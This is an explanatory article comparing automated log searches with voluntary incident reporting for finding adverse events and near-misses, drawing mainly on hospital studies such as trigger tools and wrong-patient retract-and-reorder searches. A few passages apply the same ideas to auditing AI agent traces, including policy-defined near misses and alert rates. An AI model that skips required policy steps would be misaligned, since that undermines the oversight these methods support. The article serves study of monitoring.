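# Detecting adverse events and near-misses from routine logs, compared with voluntary incident reporting

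## How reports and logs each reveal an event

In safety work, incident detection means finding out that something has gone wrong or nearly has. Organisations that do risky work, like hospitals and air traffic services, have two main ways to do this. They ask the people involved to report what happened, and they search records that the work already produces, such as prescriptions, radar tracks and computer logs. Companies that run AI agents can use both methods too, since software can log each step an agent takes.

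A drug order entered for the wrong patient can look very different in a report and in a log. Suppose a hospital doctor opens the wrong record, orders a blood thinner, notices the mistake, cancels the order four minutes later and enters it again for the right patient. The hospital's audit log, which records what each user does in the ordering system, then holds an order, a cancellation and a second order for the same drug under another patient's name, each with a time and the doctor's identity. A program can search for that sequence. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the same clinician cancels the order within 10 minutes and reorders for a different patient within the next 10.

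The doctor may also file an incident report, which could explain things the log lacks, such as that a colleague interrupted her or that two patients on the ward shared a surname. Most likely she files nothing. Jason Adelman of Columbia University, who developed the search, recalls about six voluntary reports of wrong-patient orders a year at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, compared with 10,000 errors in a year once the search was running. His figures appear in *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Some of the 10,000 will be false alarms. The gap also does not measure negligence, because few clinicians would think an order they cancelled within minutes was worth reporting.

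### Events and records

An adverse event is harm that the activity itself caused, whether or not anyone was at fault. In medicine, this means harm from the care rather than the illness. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety site, describes a patient who had a stroke during an angiography, an imaging examination of the arteries. The doctors had good reason to do the examination and did it properly, but it probably caused the stroke, so the stroke counts as an adverse event.

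A near-miss is an error or unsafe situation that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or by timely correction. In PSNet's example, a nurse hands a patient his roommate's pills. He notices that they are not his and tells her, but a confused patient might have swallowed them.

Definitions of a near miss differ on the role of luck. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) cites van der Schaaf's definition, under which something must have prevented the consequences, while PSNet also gives a wording in which the patient escapes injury "only because of chance". The difference matters for detection because logs often record a correction but usually not a lucky escape.

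A voluntary report is an account that someone involved in an event chooses to file. A routine log, such as an ordering system's audit log, is a record that a system makes automatically in the course of work, for purposes other than finding incidents.

The equivalent for an AI agent is its trace. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a command line or a booking system. The trace is the log of one run, and contains the instructions, messages, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Operators review traces after a run for debugging, audit and recovery, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field. An agent that books a flight for the wrong customer, cancels it and books it again for the right one would leave much the same sequence of entries as the doctor.

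### The two routes

An event is reported only if someone notices it and judges that it should be reported, and it is often unclear whether an event qualifies. In *Improving the Value of Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, Pronovost, Morlock and colleagues, who ran a web-based reporting system for intensive care units, give the example of insulin. A second nurse routinely checks each dose, and if she catches an error, the procedure has worked as intended. Staff in different units will disagree about whether to report that error, so the number of reports will differ between units.

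Next the person has to write up the event. Some descriptions that Pronovost and colleagues received were detailed and others very brief. One reporter wrote that the patient had died but ticked "no harm". In over 30 percent of cases, the reporter mentioned contributing factors in the free text but did not tick them on the form.

After a report is filed, somebody has to read it. The Johns Hopkins Hospital received about 11,000 reports in the first year of its reporting system and about 14,000 in the second. Pronovost and colleagues describe a health service that investigates many events superficially and few thoroughly. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019) cites a 2008 study of more than 1,600 US hospitals, which found that most had no robust process for analysing reports and acting on them.

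Detection from logs begins with a pattern in the records that suggests an event may have occurred and calls for review. Hospitals usually call this pattern a trigger. A rule written in advance flags the trigger, a reviewer confirms or dismisses it, and someone acts on the result. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies of such systems, several of them from a group of children's hospitals that used the same process. Every night the software searched the day's laboratory results or drug levels and produced a list. For each item, a clinical analyst read the patient's record and interviewed the staff who had given the care. Specialists such as pharmacists and anaesthesiologists reviewed the likely cases, and the analyst presented the results to a steering committee once a month.

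Both methods depend on human judgment, but they miss events for different reasons. An event is reported only if someone notices it and takes the trouble to report it. Log-based detection needs no witness, but it works only if the event left a trace in the log and whoever wrote the detection rule anticipated that kind of event. A misheard instruction at a bedside, for example, may leave nothing that a query could find, but a nurse who overheard it can describe it even if nobody in the hospital had anticipated that mistake.

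### What a detector can search for

Detectors rely on signs of harm, broken rules and corrections. These three kinds of sign differ in which events they can reveal and in whether someone must first have written down how the work should be done.

An order for an antidote is the standard example of a sign of harm. Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids, so an order for it suggests that a patient may have had too much of an opioid painkiller. Flumazenil reverses certain sedatives and protamine reverses the blood thinner heparin, and hospitals in the studies that Musy and colleagues reviewed used all three antidotes as triggers. Words in a patient's record can also be signs of harm. Murff, Forster and colleagues (2003), in *Electronically Screening Discharge Summaries for Adverse Medical Events*, built a tool that searched the free text of the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home.

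Detecting signs of harm requires someone who knows what harm looks like in the data, but not a written procedure for the work. The signs appear only after the patient has been harmed, and they show little about who or what caused the harm. Naloxone, for example, can be a sign that hospital care caused an overdose, but patients who overdosed before arriving also get it. Only one of the 11 studies in Musy and colleagues' review checked whether the sign was already present on admission.

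A detector can find a broken rule in a log only if the rule already exists. Air traffic control has one of the clearest rules: two aircraft must stay a set minimum distance apart. Radar records show whether they did, so the detector can compare the log with the rule and flag a breach even if nothing bad followed.

AI agents are often hard to judge because nobody has stated the rule they should follow. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which presents a tool for testing agents, describes an agent that must look up a product in a catalogue. The agent runs a search first, then looks the product up and returns a correct description. This breaks the instructions only if they require a direct lookup. The correct description doesn't show whether the search was allowed, and *AgentTrustCI* leaves it to the owner of the workflow to write the permitted path into the test.

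*PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within an organisation's policy, follows earlier work in defining a "near miss" by the written policy. The term covers a state-changing call (a tool call that alters something in the world, such as cancelling a booking) made without a step the policy required beforehand, in a task that still ended correctly. This definition is looser than the medical one, because an agent that skips a check it would have passed anyway has broken the policy but may have put no one at risk.

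The third kind, the correction, reveals the error in the opening example, where the doctor took an action and promptly undid it. Spector and colleagues explicitly assume that an order a clinician rapidly retracts is an error, and that the order placed straight afterwards, with one element changed, is the corrected version. The detector needs only a definition of "promptly undone", not a written procedure for prescribing blood thinners, because the person who did the work has already judged the action wrong.

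The assumption sometimes fails, since a doctor may also change an order because of a new laboratory result. A bigger limitation is that corrections reveal only the errors that somebody caught. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture errors that reach the patient and cause harm. The measures would also miss cases where the wrong patient receives the drug and it happens to have no effect.

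When nobody has written down how to do a task properly, reviewers can still look for signs of harm and for corrections, but they cannot check for broken rules until someone writes the rules. Much of the work people give AI agents is like this.

### Sensitivity and predictive value

Two numbers describe how well a method of detection performs. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the method finds; machine-learning researchers call it recall. Positive predictive value is the share of the method's alerts that prove to be real events, which the same researchers call precision. Write TP for the real events that the method flags, FN for the real events it misses and FP for its false alarms:

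$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{positive predictive value} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

A small study in Musy and colleagues' review tested a program that searched the text of about 500 patients' records for signs of pressure ulcers (bedsores). The researchers compared its output with a manual search. The program flagged 50 patients, of whom 28 had an ulcer and 22 did not, and it missed another 12 who had one. It therefore found 28 of the 40 patients with ulcers, a sensitivity of 70%, and 28 of its 50 flags were correct, a predictive value of 56%. Musy and colleagues found that the study reported too little detail to judge its risk of bias, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as evidence about such programs.

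Sensitivity is much harder to measure than predictive value. Measuring predictive value only requires reviewing the alerts, but measuring sensitivity requires finding the events that raised no alert, through an independent search of all the cases or a fair sample of them. In hospitals, trained reviewers usually do this by reading case records. Record review is an imperfect standard, since reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred, according to PSNet. Of the 11 studies that Musy and colleagues found, only 2 compared the automated search with a manual one.

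Predictive value can mislead because it depends heavily on how common the events are. Suppose something went wrong in 100 of an operator's 100,000 agent runs. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning it flags 1% of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
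| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 90 of the 100 events and wrongly flags 999 (1%) of the other 99,900 runs. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%, so a reviewer would dismiss about eleven alerts for every one she confirmed.

The false-alarm rate in this example is almost five times lower than in the bedsore study, where the program flagged 22 of the 458 patients without an ulcer. Its predictive value is nonetheless about a seventh as high, because 8% of those patients had an ulcer and only 0.1% of the runs contain an event. In general, with $p$ for the share of cases that contain an event, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

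$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When events are rare (small $p$), raising the sensitivity $s$ barely improves the predictive value. A detector that caught all 100 events would still have a predictive value of only 9%. Keeping the original sensitivity but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A trigger's predictive value in one setting may not hold in another. The predictive value of naloxone orders ranged from 20% to 91% across the five studies that reported it, and the median over all triggers in Musy and colleagues' review was 40%. They suspected that the spread was partly due to differences in how common adverse events were, but could not test this because the studies counted events in incompatible ways.

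### Rates, and who does the work

An event rate is the number of events divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Reports capture only some of the events, and they don't count the occasions, because nobody files a report when an order goes to the right patient. The share of events that people report is also unknown and unstable. Musy and colleagues cite evaluations in which voluntary reporting identified between 2% and 8% of harmful events. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from 1,250 to 5,000 harmful events.

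A change in the number of reports is therefore ambiguous. PSNet notes that some institutions celebrate a rise as evidence that staff feel free to report, while others celebrate a fall as evidence of fewer events. Pronovost and colleagues conclude that hospitals should treat reports as a nonrandom sample of hazards, good for finding problems to fix but useless for tracking progress. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly warns that reports to the country's confidential reporting scheme should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends, though they may be very effective for identifying hazards.

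Logs also record uneventful cases, so they can be used to calculate a rate. Clinicians in the hospital system that Spector and colleagues studied placed 21,401,986 orders in 2018, of which 11,537, or about 54 per 100,000, fitted the wrong-patient pattern with a cancellation within 30 minutes. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* used a rate of this kind to examine whether showing the patient's photograph on the screen is associated with fewer wrong-patient orders, which researchers could not have done with six reports a year. However, the rate counts alerts, some of them false, and covers only errors that the clinician caught. If clinicians caught more of their errors, the rate would rise even if they made no more of them.

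Searching a log also requires no extra work from a doctor or a pilot at the moment of the event, but someone must later review the alerts. PSNet's *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019) lists a high proportion of false positives among the disadvantages of automated surveillance. In the example of the 100,000 runs, a reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,089 alerts would need about 272 hours, or about three hours for every real event found.

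Detecting events from logs can also take up front-line staff's time. To check whether their measures worked, Spector and colleagues had researchers telephone the clinician within six hours of an alert. Two other clinicians then independently classified the event, and a third settled disagreements. To limit the disturbance, the researchers did not call anyone who had given or declined an interview in the previous three months.

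## Hospital studies that ran both methods on the same patients

A fair comparison of incident reports with logs requires the same patients over the same period. If the reports came from one ward and the logs from another, the counts could differ because one ward had sicker patients. Several hospital studies have avoided this problem by using both methods on the same patients. Much of this work concerns adverse drug events (harm from medication), because hospital computers already hold the drug orders and laboratory results needed to search for them.

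### Three methods in one hospital

*Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (Jha, Kuperman and colleagues, 1998) compared three methods on every patient admitted to nine medical and surgical units of one large referral hospital over eight months. In the first, a computer monitor searched for signs of possible harm from a drug, such as an order for naloxone, and a trained reviewer then read the patient's record to decide whether a drug had caused harm. In the second, reviewers searched patients' records intensively for events. These two searches ran independently, and the reviewers were blinded. The third was "stimulated" voluntary reporting, in which researchers prompted nurses and pharmacists to report what they saw. The prompting probably favoured reporting, since most hospitals wait for reports to arrive.

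The monitor's rules came from an earlier system that Classen and his colleagues had built at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. That system looked for sudden orders to stop a drug, orders for antidotes and certain abnormal laboratory results. It also accepted voluntary reports from staff. Jha and colleagues kept voluntary reports separate from the automated signals so that they could compare the two methods.

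The three methods together found 617 adverse drug events. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, taking eight months as 35 weeks.

| Method | Events found | Share of the 617 | Person-hours per week | Person-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer monitor | 275 | 45% | 11 | 1.4 |
| Record review | 398 | 65% | 55 | 4.8 |
| Stimulated voluntary reports | 23 | 4% | 5 | 7.6 |

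The monitor found 275 events, about twelve times as many as the 23 that nurses and pharmacists reported. The record review found 398, including 76 that the monitor also found, so the two methods together found 275 + 398 − 76 = 597 different events. Adding the staff reports brought the total to 617, so 20 of the 23 reported events were ones the other methods had missed. Without the reports, the hospital would have missed about 3% of the known events, compared with about a third without the monitor.

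The monitor and the record review also found few of the same events. The monitor found 76 of the 398 events that the reviewers found, or 19%. *Computer Adverse Drug Event (ADE) Detection and Alerts*, a chapter by Gandhi and Bates in an evidence review for AHRQ, later said that the monitor identified approximately half of the events that record review identified, which is too high. The 45% figure is the monitor's share of the events that any method found.

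Record review did little better, finding 76 of the monitor's 275 events (28%). It missed the other 199, although a reviewer who followed up the alerts confirmed them from the patients' records. Evidently, someone reading a whole record can miss an event that a reader following up a specific alert will recognise. Many studies use record review as the standard for judging other methods, and by that standard the 199 events would have counted as false alarms.

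Reporting took the least work per week but the most per event, because it identified so few events. The calculation assumes weekly effort stayed constant, and the hours may not include building the monitor. The monitor's low figure also depends on quick reviews. Its 2,620 alerts amount to about 75 a week, so 11 hours of work a week allows roughly nine minutes for each.

Most of those alerts were false. The positive predictive value was 16% in the first eight weeks and 23% in the last eight, after the researchers had modified the rules. Both figures are higher than the 10.5% implied by the totals of 275 events and 2,620 alerts. One possible explanation is that several alerts often pointed to the same event, as when a sedated patient triggers one alert for a high drug level and another for the antidote. In that case, a predictive value of 16% to 23% would mean 419 to 603 correct alerts, or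 1.5 to 2.2 per event. It is also possible that reviewers checked only some of the alerts.

Reviewers classed 51% of the monitor's events as severe, compared with 42% of those from record review. A search of this kind can also find harm that began before the patient reached the hospital. *Identifying hospital admissions due to adverse drug events using a computer-based monitor* (2001), which also covered nine units of one referral hospital for eight months, found that a drug had caused 2.3% of 3,238 admissions, or 1.4% after adjusting for sampling. Ward staff might well not think to report such an admission, because nothing went wrong on the ward.

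### Estimating how many events nobody found

Even three methods together will miss some events. Researchers can roughly estimate how many from the overlap between two of the methods. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

In Jha and colleagues' study, the monitor found 19% of the events that record review found. If it also found 19% of all the events that occurred, then its 275 events imply a total of about 1,440. Writing $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the number of events each method found and $m$ for the number that both found,

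$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{275 \times 398}{76} \approx 1{,}440$$

On this estimate, more than 800 events were missed by all three methods. The monitor would have found 19% of all events, record review 28%, and voluntary reports less than 2%.

The estimate's main assumption is that the two methods are independent, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to find an event whether or not record review found it. This is unlikely in practice, and the estimate can be too high or too low as a result.

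Suppose that 1,000 events occurred. Half affect laboratory results and are easier for the monitor to detect. The other half appear only as symptoms in the notes and are easier for the human readers to detect. Within each half, the two methods detect events independently.

| | Monitor finds | Record review finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 events that affect laboratory results | 200 | 100 | 40 |
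| 500 events that appear only as symptoms | 20 | 250 | 10 |
| All 1,000 events | 220 | 350 | 50 |

The formula gives 220 × 350 / 50 = 1,540, which is over 50% more than the true number. The methods are good at finding different events, so they find few of the same ones, which makes the formula overestimate how many events both missed.

The opposite happens if some events are easy for both methods to find. Suppose half of the 1,000 events are severe and half are mild. The monitor finds 200 of the severe events and 20 of the mild ones, and record review finds 300 and 100. The two methods would share 120 severe events and 4 mild ones, and the formula would give 220 × 400 / 124, or about 710. The severe events make the overlap large, so the formula underestimates how many events both methods missed.

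Both distortions probably affected the real study. The monitor relied on data such as drug orders, while the reviewers could also read the notes, which would push the estimate up. Severe events were probably easier for both methods to detect, which would push it down. Reviewers' mistakes would also push it up, because a false event on one list is unlikely to appear on the other. The figure of 1,440 therefore suggests that the true number was well above 617, but it isn't a reliable count.

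### Surveillance in everyday use

In *Automated Surveillance for Adverse Drug Events at a Community Hospital and an Academic Medical Center*, Kilbridge, Campbell and colleagues (2006) ran the same surveillance system in two hospitals for eight months. Pharmacists reviewed each potential event and scored its severity and how likely a drug was to have caused it. They confirmed 1,116 events at the university hospital, or 4.4 per 100 admissions, and 501 at the community hospital, or 6.2 per 100. Surveillance detected events at 3.6 times the rate of voluntary reporting at the university hospital and 12.3 times the rate at the community hospital.

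These figures imply about 1.2 reported events per 100 admissions at the university hospital and 0.5 at the community hospital. The university hospital therefore had more than twice as many reported adverse drug events per admission, but surveillance detected about 40% more per admission at the community hospital.

The surveillance figures are the more believable of the two because both hospitals used the same system and the same kind of review. The comparison is still imperfect, since the hospitals may have had different kinds of patients, and a hospital that orders more blood tests gives the software more chances to raise an alert.

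Ferranti, Horvath, Cozart and colleagues (2008) found a similar gap among adult inpatients at Duke University Hospital. AHRQ summarised their study in *Voluntary reporting and computerized surveillance work best together to identify adverse drug events*. Over seven months, surveillance detected 710 adverse drug events (6.93 per 1,000 patient days) and voluntary reporting detected 205 (1.96 per 1,000 patient days). The ratio of about 3.5 is close to the one Kilbridge and colleagues found at their university hospital, but Heidi Cozart worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

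As in Jha and colleagues' study, the two methods overlapped very little. Among high-risk drugs, diabetes drugs accounted for 68% of the events that surveillance detected. These drugs can lower a patient's blood sugar too far, which a routine blood test will show. The voluntary reports were better at identifying errors in how staff had ordered, transcribed or given a drug. About 14% of the reports that identified the point of failure described an omission. Omissions are hard for triggers to catch because a drug that was never given does not lead to an order for its antidote.

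*Automated Adverse Drug Event Detection and Intervention* (Ferranti, 2008) describes how the system was run for four years at the university hospital and two community hospitals. The team tried more than 100 rules. Every day the software compared drug and laboratory data with the rules, and pharmacists investigated each alert within 24 hours. The pharmacists agreed closely with one another on which alerts were real events. The table gives the predictive value of five of the rules. INR is a blood test for how slowly the blood clots, and a high value in a patient on the blood thinner warfarin means a risk of bleeding.

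| Rule | Duke University Hospital | Durham Regional Hospital | Duke Raleigh Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test for *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on | 72.2% | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| Vitamin K, which reverses warfarin, and an INR above 3 | 21.4% | 46.6% | 50.4% |
| Intravenous naloxone | 14.8% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| Warfarin and an INR above 4 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| The painkiller propoxyphene for a patient over 65 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

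The warfarin rules show that a clinician's response can be better evidence of harm than an abnormal test result. An INR above 4 in a patient on warfarin indicated a real event less than 10% of the time at all three hospitals. When a clinician had treated a raised INR with vitamin K, the predictive value was between 21% and 50%, even though that rule had a lower INR threshold. The propoxyphene rule performed worst because it was triggered by a risky prescription rather than by any sign of harm.

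For the first half of the project, the system searched for every category of adverse drug event, and the three pharmacists spent most of their time reviewing alerts, leaving little time to help prevent the events they found. In the third year, the university hospital limited its search to three high-risk categories, which freed one of its two pharmacists to work on improvements. Narrowing the search deliberately reduces sensitivity and makes the overall event rate impossible to compare with earlier years.

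The two community hospitals later paid for the reviews themselves. The university hospital had not done so by the end of the study, although it had the equivalent of three full-time pharmacists reviewing voluntary reports. Ferranti attributed this to a lack of support from the hospital's leaders and a long-standing habit of relying on reports. The surveillance data also lacked the detail that staff needed to work out what to change. The team used the voluntary reports to identify new safety concerns, then revised its rules to address them.

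When the team compared the two methods in children at the university hospital, surveillance also performed worse than it had in adults. The team concluded that children needed their own surveillance rules.

### The Global Trigger Tool

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), David Classen, who had worked on the LDS Hospital monitor, and colleagues including Resar compared ways of detecting adverse events of every kind. They examined 795 records from adults admitted to three large US teaching hospitals in October 2004. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured 4 adverse events. The Patient Safety Indicators, AHRQ's method of searching discharge codes by computer, found 35, and the Global Trigger Tool found 354.

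The Global Trigger Tool is a manual method for reviewing patient records. After a patient is discharged, nurses and pharmacists search the record for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug. If they find one, they read further to determine whether the patient was harmed, and a physician has to approve their conclusion. The only automated method among the three was the search of discharge codes, which missed about nine in ten of the events. The study is good evidence that voluntary reports miss most harm, but it provides no support for replacing human reviewers with a program.

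At one of the hospitals (hospital A in the paper), a physician-led team also reviewed everything available about the same patients, including their longer-term health histories and financial records. Against this standard, the Global Trigger Tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, and the Patient Safety Indicators identified 5.8%. A broader set of discharge codes from Utah and Missouri identified 46.6%, but it also flagged about 10% of the patients who had suffered no event. Voluntary reports identified none of the patients who had suffered an event.

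The 94.9% figure mostly measures how well one group of record readers agreed with another. Both groups would have missed any event that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are therefore probably a minimum. They also disclose that they all had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool and paid for part of the study.

The gap remains among the most severe events, so differences in severity do not explain it. Hospital reporting systems often concentrate on serious events, whereas 204 of the 354 events from the Global Trigger Tool were in the mildest category, temporary harm that needed treatment. But in the three most severe categories, the Global Trigger Tool still found 26 events, compared with 5 from the Patient Safety Indicators and 2 from voluntary reports, neither of which involved a death.

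The study is less informative about how often the methods found the same events. Its total of 393 events is the sum of each method's count (354 + 35 + 4), so an event that two methods found would count twice. This may well have happened, because the total includes eight events in the category for deaths, four from the Global Trigger Tool and four from the Patient Safety Indicators. The paper's mortality figures imply only about six deaths among the patients who had an adverse event. Removing duplicates could lower the reported rate of 49 events per 100 admissions, but not below about 45, which would hardly affect the comparison.

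A later study, *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients based on Global Trigger Tool method*, also found a large gap. Its 21 triggers detected adverse drug events at a rate of 28.75%, about 37 times the 0.77% rate from the hospital's reporting system (33 reports for 4,282 patients). A ratio like this mostly reflects how little the staff reported. If they had filed twice as many reports, it would have halved, even with the same trigger results.

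Trigger-guided review finds many more events than reporting does, but its counts vary widely between studies. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies of record review with the Global Trigger Tool or a similar method, covering 194,470 admissions. The average was 30 adverse events per 100 admissions (95% confidence interval 24 to 38), but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would likely fall, ran from 5 to 165.

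Some of this variation is real, since older patients and those in specialised hospitals may suffer more harm. Some comes from differences in what studies counted as an adverse event, how experienced their reviewers were, and whether they included events from before admission or after discharge. For example, some studies counted harm from care that staff failed to give, while others counted only harm from care they gave. Eggenschwiler and colleagues found that many studies did not describe these choices well enough to explain the variation. A hospital can use record review to track its own rate if it keeps the procedure the same, but comparing its rate with another hospital's is risky.

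### Programs that read the notes

Much of the evidence of harm is in what clinicians write rather than in orders or test results. In *Automated Detection of Adverse Events Using Natural Language Processing of Discharge Summaries*, Melton and Hripcsak (2005) tested a program that used natural language processing, which extracts information from ordinary text. The program searched discharge summaries for 45 types of event that New York State defines for its hospital reporting system.

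Staff reported 322 events during the comparison period. The program found 110 of these, or about a third, and another 594 that nobody had reported. Together the two methods found 916 events, of which the program found 704 (77%) and staff reported 322 (35%).

Reports were the only source for 212 of the 916 events (23%) here, compared with 3% in the earlier study by Jha and colleagues. This may be partly because the state's definitions gave staff a list of events to report. The program was also more limited than Jha and colleagues' reviewers, who had the patients' full records. It could search only the discharge summary, so it could not find events the doctor had left out.

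More recent systems use machine learning, which learns from examples instead of following written rules. Southern, Cheligeer and colleagues (*Accuracy of EMR-based algorithms for Adverse Event Detection*, 2026) combined machine learning with natural language processing to develop 17 algorithms for electronic records at a large hospital. They used record review as the reference standard and linked 10,659 patients' records to discharge data. Reviewers had found at least one adverse event in 2,069 of these patients.

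For adverse events of any kind, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 63% and a positive predictive value of 72%. For those patients, that works out to about 1,300 correct alerts, 500 false alerts and 770 patients whose adverse events the software missed. A reviewer would dismiss only about one alert in four, whereas Jha and colleagues' reviewers dismissed about four in five. But the two studies counted different things. Southern and colleagues looked for any adverse event, which about one patient in five had, and predictive value is higher when events are common. Individual types of event were rarer, each affecting between 0.2% and 6% of patients.

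Southern and colleagues' sensitivity is not comparable with Jha and colleagues' 45% either, because they measured it against the events that reviewers had found, while Jha and colleagues used the events that any of three methods had found. In Jha and colleagues' study, record review missed most of the events that the monitor found. If it missed events here too, then some of the 500 false alerts were real, and the true number of missed events was higher than 770. Southern and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with voluntary reports, so their results don't show how many reported events the newer software would miss.

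### Whether detection made care safer

The comparisons above counted events after they had happened and were not designed to test whether patients later came to less harm, so they do not show that finding more events prevents any. The closest evidence on prevention comes from studies in which a computer alerted clinicians while they could still act.

Gandhi and Bates found five such studies, with mixed results. The most rigorous was a randomised trial by Kuperman and colleagues (1999), in which a computer paged physicians about dangerous laboratory results. Physicians who received the pages ordered treatment after a median of 1 hour, compared with 1.6 hours for the others, but the number of adverse events did not differ significantly between the two groups.

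Two studies comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts had more encouraging results. Rind and colleagues (1994) tested alerts about rising creatinine, a sign that the kidneys are failing, in patients on drugs that can damage the kidneys. Physicians changed or stopped the drug about 22 hours sooner, and the risk of serious kidney damage fell by 55%, although the confidence interval ran from 6% to 78%. Evans and colleagues (1994) found that severe adverse drug events fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per 1,000 patient days. Gandhi and Bates were cautious about this result because part of the improvement was a fall in allergic reactions among patients with no known allergy, and they could not see how an alert would have prevented those. Before-and-after studies also cannot rule out that other changes at the hospital caused the improvement.

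The Duke software ran once a day on the previous 24 hours of data, which was good enough for counting events but often too late to prevent them. The team stopped tracking how often alerts led to a change in treatment, partly because of this delay and partly because few clinicians had adopted the system. The team then tried a separate system that immediately paged physicians about patients on blood thinners.

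The five studies that Gandhi and Bates reviewed tested whether computer alerts were better than no alerts, and none compared alerts with a reporting system. To decide how to divide its staff between reviewing alerts and investigating reports, a hospital would need a trial that compared how much harm each prevents for the same effort.

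## Near-misses recognised by a quick correction

Most of the hospital comparisons concerned harm. A near-miss usually leaves no abnormal blood test or antidote order to search for, but the log may contain the clinician's correction, as in the wrong-patient search from the opening example. The full name of that search is the wrong-patient retract-and-reorder measure, and it flags an event when the log contains this sequence:

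1. A clinician places an order for patient A.
2. The same clinician cancels that order within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the same order for patient B.

According to Spector and colleagues, the query skips computer-generated orders and batch orders, such as flu vaccines for a high-risk group. It needs no written procedure for prescribing. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews 15 papers on such searches, and this method was one of the two most common.

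### Checking the flags with the clinicians

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested the search at Montefiore Medical Center in New York between May and August 2010. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after a flagged event to ask what had happened. The interviews confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%).

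The National Quality Forum (NQF), a US body that endorses healthcare quality measures, endorsed the search in 2015. NQF's *Measure Worksheet*, the file for its 2020 review, reports a second test at NewYork-Presbyterian. Although the hospital used different record software, interviews there confirmed 188 of 245 events (76.7%).

The researchers in the second test called whichever clinicians they could reach on weekdays during office hours, so the sample may not represent night shifts. Some clinicians may also have been reluctant to admit a mistake, which would make the true figure higher. Because the researchers called only clinicians whose orders the search had flagged, they could not tell from the interviews how many wrong-patient orders the search missed.

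The researchers also checked whether the 10-minute limit was sensible by interviewing clinicians about 84 slower events, of up to 30 minutes. Only 24 (29%) were wrong-patient orders. About 73% of all events within the 30-minute limits also met the 10-minute limits. Of every 100 events, then, the 73 quick ones would include about 56 real errors and the 27 slower ones about 8. The shorter limit keeps nearly 90% of the real errors and removes more than half of the false alarms.

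The interviews also pointed to a different cause for these errors, which the order log alone would not have shown. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that clinicians were clicking on the name next to the right one in a list of patients. Spector and colleagues report that this accounted for only 10.6% of wrong-patient orders in the interviews, while interruptions accounted for 80.6%.

### Where the comparison with voluntary reports comes from

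Adelman and colleagues then ran the search on the 2009 orders from four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 of them for the wrong patient, or 58 per 100,000. This estimate already allows for false alarms, so the search must have flagged about 6,900 events. One in 6 clinicians had placed at least one wrong-patient order, and 1 in 37 hospital patients had received an order meant for somebody else, which the clinician then cancelled.

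Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page about Adelman's research, compares these roughly 5,000 orders with the nine a year that voluntary reporting had suggested for an average hospital. NQF's worksheet traces the nine to an analysis of 7,029 voluntarily reported medication errors in 2003, which found a mean of nine wrong-patient orders per institution across 120 institutions with electronic ordering. Those data were six years older than Montefiore's, and the institutions may have been much smaller. The worksheet also gives the period as seven months, which would make the annual figure about 15.

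Dividing 5,246 by nine therefore gives a meaningless ratio. Adelman gives a better comparison from NewYork-Presbyterian, with about six reports a year and 10,000 events from the search. If 76.7% of those events were real, staff reported fewer than one in a thousand wrong-patient orders. The report and event counts are round figures from an interview, not study results, but the gap is so large that moderate errors in either would hardly change the conclusion.

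### Trials that count corrections

A trial needs enough events to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose a hospital receives nine reports of wrong-patient orders a year and introduces a check that prevents 40% of the errors. It would then expect five or six reports, but the number could easily fall that far without the check.

Adelman and colleagues used the search in a randomised trial of two such checks between December 2010 and June 2011. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions, or 3,281,544 orders according to ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012). One group had to click to confirm the patient's displayed name, sex and age when they opened the order screen. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. The third group had no check.

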